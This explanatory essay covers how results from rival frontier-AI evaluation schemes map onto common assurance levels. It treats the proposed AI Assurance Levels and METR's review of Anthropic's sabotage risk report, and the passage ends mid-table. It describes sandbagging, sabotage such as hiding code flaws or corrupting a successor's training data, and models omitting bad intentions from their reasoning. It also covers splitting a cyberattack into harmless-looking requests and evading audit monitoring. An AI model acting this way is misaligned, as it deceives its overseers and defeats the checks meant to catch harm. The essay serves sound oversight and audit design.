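# Mapping the Results of Competing AI Evaluation Schemes onto Common Assurance Levels

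## What evaluation schemes and assurance levels measure

Developers, government institutes, academic groups and specialist firms test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Each tester uses an evaluation scheme, which is a set of tests or inspection methods with rules for turning the findings into a reported result. That result may be a percentage, a verdict such as "threshold not reached" or a written opinion. Some researchers have proposed common assurance levels for such results. An assurance level is a graded statement of how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Mapping the results of rival schemes onto common levels raises the questions of whether the results are comparable at all and how to keep the mapping current, since testers often revise their schemes.

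Suppose a regulator has three documents about one model and must decide what they jointly support. The model scored 71% on a benchmark of biology questions. Its developer states that the model has not reached the company's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. An outside auditor writes that it found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks in three weeks of testing. All three results sound reassuring, but they can't simply be added together, because the benchmark tests biology knowledge, the developer's finding concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, and the auditor looked at cyberattacks. The three testers may also have used different versions of the model.

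### Four kinds of scheme

A benchmark is a standardized test that measures an ability numerically, so people can compare models with each other and over time. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of LAB-Bench, which measures performance on practical biology research tasks. Benchmarks are quick to run, but they often give only a partial view of what a model can do.

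A capability threshold is the point, defined in a developer's own safety policy, at which a dangerous ability calls for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in creating and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. The developer can check that the model scores consistently lower on benchmarks than an older model it already judged safe. It can test for a particular skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it can simulate a large part of the threat with two groups of novices, only one of which has the model, and measure how much more often that group succeeds. Readers therefore can't tell from the verdict "threshold not reached" alone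 whether it rests on a quick run of automated tests or a long trial with human subjects.

Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model hold. Testers might spend forty hours trying to talk a model into giving instructions that its developer trained it to refuse, then report how many attempts worked. These results can become outdated because a developer who learns of a hole will usually try to close it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that uncovered safety issues, which developers then addressed before launch. Those fixes improved safety, but they also meant that the original findings no longer described the current system.

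In an audit, a qualified party examines an organization's records, claims and technology to establish whether its claims are accurate or whether it meets a standard. An auditor might read a company's release records and interview its staff to learn whether it followed its own rules before a launch. A benchmark usually covers a model, a safeguard test covers a model plus its filters, and an audit may cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole by one of these parts.

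### How dangerous, and how well known

A risk level grades how dangerous a model or system is, while an assurance level grades the confidence behind a conclusion, whether the conclusion is good or bad. People easily confuse the two, partly because both use short scales with "high" at one end. The table gives an invented example of each combination, all about help with biological weapons.

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
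|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | A quick benchmark run finds nothing worrying | Months of trials with novices find no useful help from the model |
| **High risk** | One tester reports a single alarming answer | Repeated trials show that novices with the model succeed far more often |

If a single scale ranks models by safety, a model rated "low risk, weak evidence" places above one rated "high risk, strong evidence," even though it has barely been tested. Ranking by confidence in the evidence instead puts the dangerous model on top. Averaging safety and confidence could place both models at the same middle level, and a reader who sees only that level can't tell whether a model needs more testing or is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards or not be released at all.

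Testers should report the risk level and the strength of the evidence separately, because different users will weigh weak evidence differently. A ministry buying a model for defence work should tolerate less uncertainty than a firm that wants help with marketing copy, and neither can separate the two quantities once the tester has combined them. A regulator may still reasonably treat weak evidence as a reason for caution and raise the risk level when making a decision.

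Brundage and colleagues accept in principle that an assurance level is separate from a safety grade. An auditor, they write, could reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. Most of their own examples are favourable because, they explain, the auditor and company work together and the company may fix problems before anyone publishes the results. If audits go that way in practice, published high-assurance findings will mostly be favourable too, and readers will learn to mistake the assurance level for a safety grade.

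### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors have long used levels of confidence, and writers on AI audits borrow their vocabulary. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which issues international standards for this work, distinguishes two levels. According to its *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), an audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. A review gives limited assurance, which is substantially lower but still meaningful to the people who rely on it.

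With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a direct opinion that the accounts are, in all material respects, in line with the rules. With limited assurance, the reviewer writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that they are not. Limited assurance also takes less work. According to the IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 2* (2021), a reviewer of interim accounts mostly questions the people responsible for the finances and compares figures, such as this quarter's sales with last quarter's or with the budget. The reviewer does not ordinarily have to corroborate the answers.

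The auditor's letter in the regulator's file uses this weaker, negative form. Brundage and colleagues give much the same sentence as a sample conclusion for "limited" assurance, the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The letter covers only what the auditor found in three weeks of searching. How well those findings support the conclusion that the model lacks the ability depends on how hard the auditor looked.

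Under the IAASB standards, limited assurance is a range, running from just above the least assurance that would more than trivially raise a user's confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore provide very different levels of assurance, which is why the standard requires the report to summarize the procedures. The level also cannot ordinarily be quantified. A practitioner judges it, so there is no number, such as "80% sure", that a mapping onto a common scale could recover.

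Assurance standards use the term "criteria" for the yardsticks against which something is measured. Criteria suitable for a reasonable-assurance engagement are also suitable for a limited-assurance one, and vice versa, so doing more assurance work cannot make unsuitable criteria suitable. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Even if both figures were audited to the highest standard, they would still describe different things.

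### What a valid mapping needs

A mapping assigns each result of one scheme a place on another scale. It is meaningful only if the two schemes meet five conditions.

Competing schemes have to test the same system for their results to be comparable, and a model's name is not enough to identify that system. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* notes that results for what is nominally one system can change with the exact model version, the prompt, the software framework, and the temperature (a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers). Repeated runs can differ even when all of these are fixed.

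Results from two evaluation schemes can be mapped onto a common assurance level only if the schemes measure the same construct, meaning the property a test is meant to capture as opposed to the score it yields. Hazardous knowledge and practical help to a novice are different constructs. A model could answer every written question about a pathogen and still be useless to a novice in the laboratory. Contamination can also change the construct being measured, even when the test stays the same. If the questions and answers were in a newer model's training data, its score partly reflects memorization, while an older model's score on the same questions does not.

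Elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do, has to be comparable. It includes prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training, and much of it is built into the harness, the software around the model during a test. If one laboratory allows a single attempt without tools and another allows fifty attempts with a code interpreter, a difference between their results may be due more to the laboratories' methods than to the models. Refusals cause a similar problem, and the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses to.

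The schemes also need an anchor, something they share that can be used to align their scales. In school testing, the anchor is often a third test. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes a design in which one group of students takes tests A and C, another takes B and C, and statisticians use C to connect A with B. The anchor must have the same content as the tests it connects. Two AI laboratories could use a shared set of tasks as the anchor, or they could both test the same few models. An observed outcome can also serve if it happens often enough to count, though everyone hopes the gravest AI risks never will.

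Finally, the mapping must include a stated uncertainty. This matters most near a cut score, the value on a continuous scale where one level ends and the next begins. If level 3 starts at 60 and a model scores 62, give or take 4, the report should give the result as "level 2 or 3", because a cautious user would most want to know that the model may not reach level 3.

### Grades of linking

School testing has the most developed theory of such mappings. Linking, the field's general term, means connecting scores on different tests and reporting them on a common scale. The National Academies' *Coming to Terms* describes the goal as letting people compare one student's performance on one test with other students' performance on different tests. Temperature conversion is the ideal case. 35 degrees Celsius is always 95 degrees Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same thing and the formula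 is exact. Links between tests are never exact, and the National Research Council sorts them into four grades by strength.

Equating applies to forms of a single test built to one blueprint, with about the same difficulty and reliability, for use under the same conditions and for the same purposes. The simplest version, linear equating, matches the average and the spread of the two sets of scores:

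$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(x - \mu_X)$$

Here $x$ is a score on form X, $y$ is its equivalent on form Y, $\mu$ is the average score on a form and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If X has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and Y has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then a 60 on X becomes a 600 on Y. The same rule also converts scores on Y to scores on X. It should also not matter to test takers which form they get.

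Calibration links tests that share a framework but differ in length or statistical properties, such as a short screening test and its full version. It puts their scores on one scale, but scores from the less reliable test keep their larger margin of error. A common method, item response theory, places individual questions on the scale instead of the whole test. It needs many questions and a large, representative group of test takers. Such a group is hard to assemble for AI, because the test takers are models and there are far fewer models than schoolchildren.

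Projection predicts a score on one test from a score on another, without assuming that the two measure the same thing. It uses regression, which in the simplest case multiplies the slope in the formula above by the correlation between the tests. With a correlation of 0.8, a 60 on X predicts only 580 on Y, and a 580 on Y predicts 56.4 on X, not the original 60. A projection therefore works in only one direction. It also pulls predictions towards the average, which is a drawback in a safety setting, where extreme cases matter most.

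Moderation is the weakest grade of linking, used for tests with different specifications and different groups of test takers. Statistical moderation matches the distributions of scores. In social or judgmental moderation, a panel decides that a "proficient" on one test corresponds to a "good" on another. Such links support only very general comparisons.

Under this scheme, two editions of one benchmark, written to the same specification, could come close to equating. A benchmark score might be projected onto the result of a trial with novices if enough models had gone through both. An auditor's letter and a developer's threshold finding share no test and have no score distributions to match, so they can be linked only by judgment. Better statistics would not change this. *Linking Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, 1992), a standard reference for these grades, warns against the belief that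 statistical methods can make all tests comparable. Two reports can also differ even when the testers measured the same thing. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) notes that a testing program can report performance against standards set by experts or by relative standing within a group of test takers. The same answers could earn a "pass" in one report and "bottom quarter" in another.

### Fragmentation and revision

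Having many schemes that keep changing imposes two costs, fragmentation and revision.

Many schemes judge the same models, with no agreed way to read their results together. This fragmentation duplicates work, because without assessments that everyone accepts, each customer or agency has to run its own checks or go without. It also makes scores hard to interpret. Whether 90% on an evaluation is excellent or merely good depends on the case, according to Manheim. The most damaging effect may be shopping for a lenient evaluator, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent with standard terms of engagement. The National Research Council recounts that a plan to let Californian school districts choose among several linked tests raised the same worry, and the state settled on a single test.

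A developer can benefit from shopping for an evaluator even if none has low standards. According to old testing lore, a candidate who expects to do badly should pick the less reliable form of a test, because its larger margin of error gives them a better chance of a lucky score. A developer with poor safeguards would have the same reason to prefer the noisier of two equally strict evaluators.

Still, a single scheme would not clearly be better. Mislevy also cautions against relying on one test, and several independent methods can catch failures that any one of them would miss.

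When a scheme is revised, its labels can stay the same while their meaning changes. Last year's "level 2" and this year's may rest on different tasks, cut scores or harnesses. Manheim observes that evaluations are changing faster than the frameworks for using them. Revisions can also make any table of equivalences between schemes out of date. A large American study that linked eight reading tests in the 1970s was obsolete by the time it came out, mainly because the tests had changed.

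The model can also change while the test stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once their key assumptions fail. Such a rule handles changes to the model, but comparing levels across two editions of a test still requires a new link each time. Freezing the test doesn't solve the problem either, because models improve until they all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

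## AI Assurance Levels: a proposed common scale for audits

A scale that grades the audit instead of the model avoids this ceiling, because audits do not become more thorough as models become more capable. Brundage and colleagues proposed such a scale, the AI Assurance Levels, in January 2026. Each level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion about a frontier developer's safety and security practices.

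Miles Brundage was previously OpenAI's policy chief. The paper came out alongside the launch of his nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a kind of think tank that does not aim to be the auditor itself, although it plans some pilot audits. At least one of its funders has a commercial interest in audits. According to The Decoder, they include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that considers whether a model has been audited.

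Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They propose four levels instead of a single standard because an audit thorough enough for two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty would be far too expensive for a bank choosing a chatbot.

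### Judging a company by one part of it

Much of the scale's purpose is to control abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. For example, a developer's public chatbot might refuse 99 of every 100 requests for help with hacking, and an auditor might correctly confirm that figure. The company could still be a serious source of risk, and Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

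The auditor may have looked only at the company's best-behaved system, a problem called portfolio blindness. Developers run many models at once, and this company might also have an internal research model that refuses nothing, or a preview version with weaker filters for a business partner.

The system may also change after the audit. In configuration drift, the developer changes the software around the model, while the model can stay the same. If the developer lets its chatbot run code a week after the auditor leaves, or loosens a filter because customers complained, the 99% figure applies only to the earlier version of the product.

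Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A user might split a cyberattack into ten harmless-looking questions and ask each in a new chat, or use a program that feeds one answer into the next request. The chatbot would have no obvious reason to refuse any single request. Assessing parts separately can also make an auditor overestimate the risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little danger behind strong controls.

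Finally, a company may protect its product well but its trade secrets badly, which the paper calls a boundary mismatch. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the company's filters, so it then hardly matters how often the public chatbot refuses requests.

Testing the chatbot with 10,000 requests instead of 100 would have measured the same part of the company more precisely, but it would not have prevented any of these mistakes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat the company as the main unit of analysis and to look at its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together.

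### What each level stops taking on trust

Every audit relies on some statements that the auditor has not checked, but at higher levels auditors replace more of them with direct evidence. One such statement is a company's claim that it has not secretly trained a powerful model. At AAL-1, the auditor has little more than the company's written statements. At AAL-2, the auditor can look at samples of training logs and at records of how the company used its computing power. These might reveal careless record-keeping, but not a training run that staff deliberately kept out of the records. At AAL-3, the auditor has detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models, and should catch major hidden runs if the accounts of computing power are good enough. At AAL-4, auditors also inspect data centres at short notice, check the hardware and offer bounties to whistleblowers,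 which should expose even fairly small hidden runs.

The main divide is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Financial auditors distinguish unintentional error from fraud, and the two lower levels can find errors but are much less likely to expose fraud. The two higher levels also try to rule out deliberate deception. Brundage discussed such deception in a 2026 interview with Lawfare as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests.

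| Level | Typical length | Access to the technology | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 | Ready |
| **AAL-2** (moderate) | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
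| **AAL-3** (high) | Several years | Full access to all models | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4** (very high) | Continuous | Full access, plus checks on the hardware | Nobody has found a completely new way around the checks | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

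An AAL-1 audit examines one system. The auditors have black-box access, which means they can send the system queries but can't see its inner workings. They get more access than an ordinary customer because they can read the model's written reasoning, see the scores it gives to possible next words, and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They run private tests for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and do some red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. They also read documents the company provides and interview key staff about its governance.

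This is enough to find dangerous abilities that appear under standard test methods, such as writing working exploit code. It should also reveal basic failures in the safeguards and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out, practices that differ from the paperwork, and anything the company hides. A single organization or small team can do the work, with lighter independence rules than at higher levels. The paper's sample conclusion resembles the letter in the regulator's file, which reported no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that standards in some other fields would not count such an engagement as an audit. Its conclusions also go out of date quickly and reveal little about the company as a whole.

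At AAL-2, the auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they have gathered themselves. They get grey-box access, a partial view inside the key systems, and can examine those systems with the safeguards removed. The company also gives them its unredacted safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The auditors repeat some of the company's own tests to verify that it ran them as described, and they look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. They develop a statistical signature of the model they tested to confirm that customers are using the same one, which rules out some configuration drift. They also interview staff in several departments to learn how the company makes decisions in practice.

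An AAL-2 audit can find negligence, cherry-picked test results, and differences between policy and practice, but it can miss long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditors did not sample. Accredited organizations would do the work, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit and specialists for subjects such as biosafety. These organizations could not depend too heavily on one client's fees, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. In the example conclusion, the auditors independently reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure for the launch in question.

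AAL-3 auditors have white-box access, meaning they can examine the internals of every model. They can also look into any process or decision and read internal communications about safety as the work goes on. Automated tools monitor how models behave and how the company uses its computing power, while the auditors review training runs, launches and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. The auditors should uncover most concealment and corner-cutting, but they could still miss collusion between several parties, tampering with the monitoring, or chips compromised before delivery.

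Several accredited auditors would do this work over several years, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. An oversight body would receive their unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. In the example conclusion, the auditors can continuously see all major training runs and deployments, and the accounts of computing power show no undisclosed run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

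AAL-4 is for a party of that kind and provides "very high assurance", a term with no settled definition in auditing. The paper uses it to connect audits with the verification of arms control treaties. An AAL-4 audit could, for example, check whether the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on basic AI safety standards. Several independently chosen teams would examine the company without sharing tools or other dependencies. They would test some chips to destruction to check for tampering, use logs that reveal any alteration, and make unannounced visits. Other specialists would attack the verification methods to find weaknesses.

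These teams should detect deliberate deception, including systems that the company secretly runs without safeguards. They could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in long-trusted cryptography. Governments would probably have to take part, to enforce the findings and provide access to national security information. In the sample conclusion, hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company has kept to agreed limits on further training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to evade them.

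### Costs and progress so far

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, which are for engagements of different lengths. Since AAL-3 runs for several years, its total cost could be many times that of an AAL-2 audit. Automation may lower prices, but auditors may also need to spend more on computing power as the consequences of missing something grow, which could cancel out the savings.

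The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It suggests that this group could be defined as companies that, within the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. It does not settle which companies should eventually need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

AAL-1 largely describes work that was already happening. Brundage and colleagues count a few recent assessments as early examples, and Fortune compared Level 1 to the external evaluations that AI laboratories use. The expected date for AAL-2 has passed, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have publicly claimed an AAL-2 audit or an AAL-3 pilot. This may be partly because the scale depends on institutions that do not yet exist. AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, and the paper recommends creating a programme to accredit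 them. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still argued for a body that could provide accreditation.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to carry out the first phase of its "embedded" evaluations, which may be the nearest thing to a step towards AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues list embedding auditors with at least an ordinary employee's access to information as a simple way to monitor a company continuously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Even full access would not establish an assurance level, because auditors would still need to know which files matter. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*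 (2026) considers how to make the results of such access useful.

The higher levels also face technical obstacles. Auditors have to know that they are seeing everything important, which is hard to prove when someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They need continuous updates, because a company can disable a safeguard almost instantly. Much of the information they need is commercially sensitive or relevant to national security, so the company has good reasons not to hand it over.

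Cryptography could ease this last problem. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove a statement about a private system without revealing anything else about it. The company would first publish a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of the system, so that it could not secretly substitute a different system later. These methods need too much computation to be practical at scale. In a related experiment, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried evaluations in which each side kept its information private, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The 2027 dates therefore depend on significant investment as well as developers' willingness to cooperate.

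### Keeping the levels current

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if the rules for these audits are too rigid, auditors may tick boxes and overlook real risks, but if the rules are too loose, developers can shop for a favourable opinion and auditors can skimp on the work.

Rigid rules are subject to Goodhart's Law. Once a measure becomes a target, people tend to work towards it at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. If every AAL-2 auditor had to rerun the same five tests, a developer could prepare its model for those five. Such rules also go out of date, because standards bodies often take years to revise their documents and AI capabilities can change within months.

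The paper proposes keeping the goals of an audit fixed while letting its practices change. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. One of the board's standards sets out what an auditor has to achieve and gives only general guidance on how. Similarly, an AAL-2 auditor's goal could always be to find out whether a company follows its own release rules. The auditor might do this today by reading checklists and interviewing staff, and in two years by searching automated logs.

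Some parts of the scale should keep their meaning over time better than others. "Auditors have ruled out carelessness but not fraud" could mean much the same in 2030 as in 2026. But an AAL-1 audit finds dangerous abilities that surface under industry-standard methods, and those methods will change. The label will stand for stronger evidence if testers get better at eliciting these abilities, but it could stand for weaker evidence if models get better at hiding them. Readers comparing AAL-1 reports from different years would therefore need to know which methods the auditors used.

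Findings would expire automatically through certificates. Each certificate would list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. It would also define what counts as a material change, one big enough to require a new evaluation. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. A certificate could also expire on a set date.

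To notice these changes, auditors would check some parts of a company more often than others. They might examine its governance and safety culture once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A new training run, product launch or security incident would trigger its own review. Automated tools would monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the public system's behaviour, and alert the auditors to any departure from what they had certified.

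Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change has to be before a certificate lapses. If a developer edits its chatbot's standing instructions three times a week and every edit cancels the certificate, the company will almost never have a valid one. But if edits never cancel it, configuration drift becomes a problem again. Information security and aviation already have rules for certified organizations that change, but AI systems may change far more often, and sometimes so gradually that no single update looks important. Until auditors agree on a threshold, two of them could disagree about whether the same update invalidates a certificate.

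An overseer of auditors would handle questions like this. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would write baseline standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious violations. Designing this body would also involve specifying the levels more rigorously. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, and its funding would come from varied sources, to keep any one government from controlling it. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

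According to the paper, creating such a body may take time, and pressure from customers, investors and insurers is expected to fill the gap for now. Governments have begun to consider parts of the problem. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that a group of experts in California was due to recommend in November whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit.

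An overseer could ease the dilemma but not remove it. It could update the required methods faster than a legislature could, and punish an auditor who used that flexibility to please a client. But it would still have to date the levels and explain how each version relates to the previous one.

### Would two auditors assign the same level?

Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions of the levels "preliminary sketches", and the descriptions do not settle where some audits belong. For example, a team might have full access to a model's internals but only for three weeks, which combines AAL-3 access with an AAL-1 timetable. Another team might spend a year testing through black-box queries, with roughly AAL-1 access and an AAL-3 timetable.

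An audit can be hard to place on the scale because each level combines several dimensions: the length of the audit, the depth of access, the methods, the range of systems examined, and the independence of the auditors. Combining them makes some sense, since auditors who want to rule out deception generally need more time, deeper access and greater independence, so these will often rise together. When they don't, an overseer could assign the lowest level that any of them reaches. This rule is cautious, but it would put a year of careful testing on the same level as three hurried weeks. Reporting each dimension separately would preserve the difference, although buyers and regulators would lose the convenience of a single grade.

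The range of systems an audit covers causes a problem for the scale, because scope and confidence are different quantities. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and an AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. An auditor might be nearly certain of a narrow finding about one chatbot and much less sure about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues would reply that the levels measure confidence about the company, so a narrow scope is a reason for low confidence. That is consistent, but their example conclusions concern four different claims, from help with cyberattacks to limits on further training. A reader who compares an AAL-1 conclusion about hacking with an AAL-3 conclusion about hidden training runs can tell which audit was more thorough, but not which company is safer or which handles hacking better.

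A wider scope may also make auditors less consistent. Anka Reuel, one of the paper's co-authors, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variance. Her remark concerns evaluations of AI systems, but it probably applies to audits of whole companies too. If so, auditors might disagree most at the levels where users expect the most confidence.

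The names of the levels may also cause confusion. Accountants already use "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, and the AAL scale keeps the first term, drops the second and adds "moderate", "high" and "very high". Since the IAASB describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, an accountant might equate it with AAL-3, the "high" level, even though ordinary financial audits do not involve years of continuous monitoring. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* raises a broader concern about redefining assurance when an existing profession has spent decades working out what makes a report credible. Brundage and colleagues draw on that profession's methods, and ordinary financial audits were not designed to catch a hidden training run. Still, an official table linking the AALs to the accountants' terms would help prevent misunderstandings. The abbreviation "AAL" also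 stands for Authenticator Assurance Level in digital security, and Brundage and colleagues learned late in their work that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" to mean something very different.

The largest gap is the lack, as yet, of published data showing that two auditors would assign the same level to the same audit, or reach the same conclusion if they carried it out separately. Brundage and colleagues propose to measure agreement on conclusions through inter-rater studies, in which several auditors receive the same evidence and researchers record how often they agree. They also want outside reviewers to check whether audit reports contain enough detail for a reader to place them on the AAL scale. A study of the levels could combine these ideas by giving several reviewers the same reports and asking each to assign a level.

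Such a study would have to allow for agreement by chance, especially while most audits are at AAL-1. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 reports and agree on the level of 80. If each of them labels 80 reports AAL-1 and the other 20 AAL-2, they would agree on about 68 even if they handed out the labels at random. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

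Here $p_o$ is the share of reports on which the reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the reviewers in this example are much less consistent than "80% agreement" suggests.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest re-performance, in which a second auditor with equivalent access repeats an audit. This tests the auditors' practical choices as well as their judgment, since two teams may run different tests or interview different people. Re-performance would be fairly simple at AAL-1, as long as the company kept the tested version of its system available. At AAL-2, it could cost another million dollars. At AAL-3, a full repeat would take years and the company would have changed since the first audit, so an overseer would probably have to repeat only selected parts.

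Agreement also would not prove the auditors were right, because two teams that trust the same false statement can make the same mistake. For the higher levels, the paper proposes a more direct test in which independent teams try to fake hardware reports, get around the monitoring or build hidden systems. This would show how often the checks catch a deception that the testers know is there. An overseer could try something similar at AAL-2 by having a company plant a few errors in its records and counting how many the auditors find.

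## Translating one assessment onto three rival scales

Studies of agreement between auditors need a collection of published reports, and few exist. Placing a single report on several scales can still reveal some of the difficulties of translating between them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good candidate because Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI models can act autonomously in dangerous ways. Some of its staff co-wrote the AAL paper, so that classification is not independent.

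### What METR reviewed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that sabotage risk was very low, but not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a flaw in the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the report in October 2025 as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy.

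The report examines nine ways sabotage could happen and makes three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it can't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

METR mainly assessed this argument and the evidence for it. It had measured Claude models' abilities before but ran no new tests for the review. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by its own staff, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

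To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had conducted only one interview by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One checklist item concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details in written follow-up questions, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

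The review began on August 20 and covers the version of the report that METR received on October 26. The published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's points. Before publication, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Of the 16 claims it rated, it agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning and that it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its main objection was that the model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without ever writing them down. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. Its conclusion is a little awkward to translate because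 the review's summary calls the risk "low", while the body calls the risk from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4 "very low", and a risk scale might have a separate level for each.

### On the AAL scale

The review fits AAL-1 in most respects. Its length is typical of that level, and METR relied heavily on Anthropic's statements. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than into an earlier model. AAL-2 would also have required interviews across several departments.

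But AAL-1 auditors normally run private tests of their own, which METR did not do for this review. METR did read Anthropic's unredacted report, which closely resembles a safety case, and auditors would usually see a safety case only at AAL-2. An overseer that assigned each audit the lowest level reached by any part of it would have to decide whether the missing tests put this review below AAL-1.

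The wording of METR's conclusion doesn't establish the review's assurance level. METR directly agreed with Anthropic instead of using the negative wording typical of limited assurance, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit reports in general might say the auditor agrees that the company's risk is currently low. They want every report to state its assurance level. METR's review, published about three months before their scale, doesn't state one.

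### On the Access Levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for evaluators' access, which is one of the things confidence depends on. Its Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, describe how much of a model an outside evaluator may examine, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. Each level includes everything in the level below.

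| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
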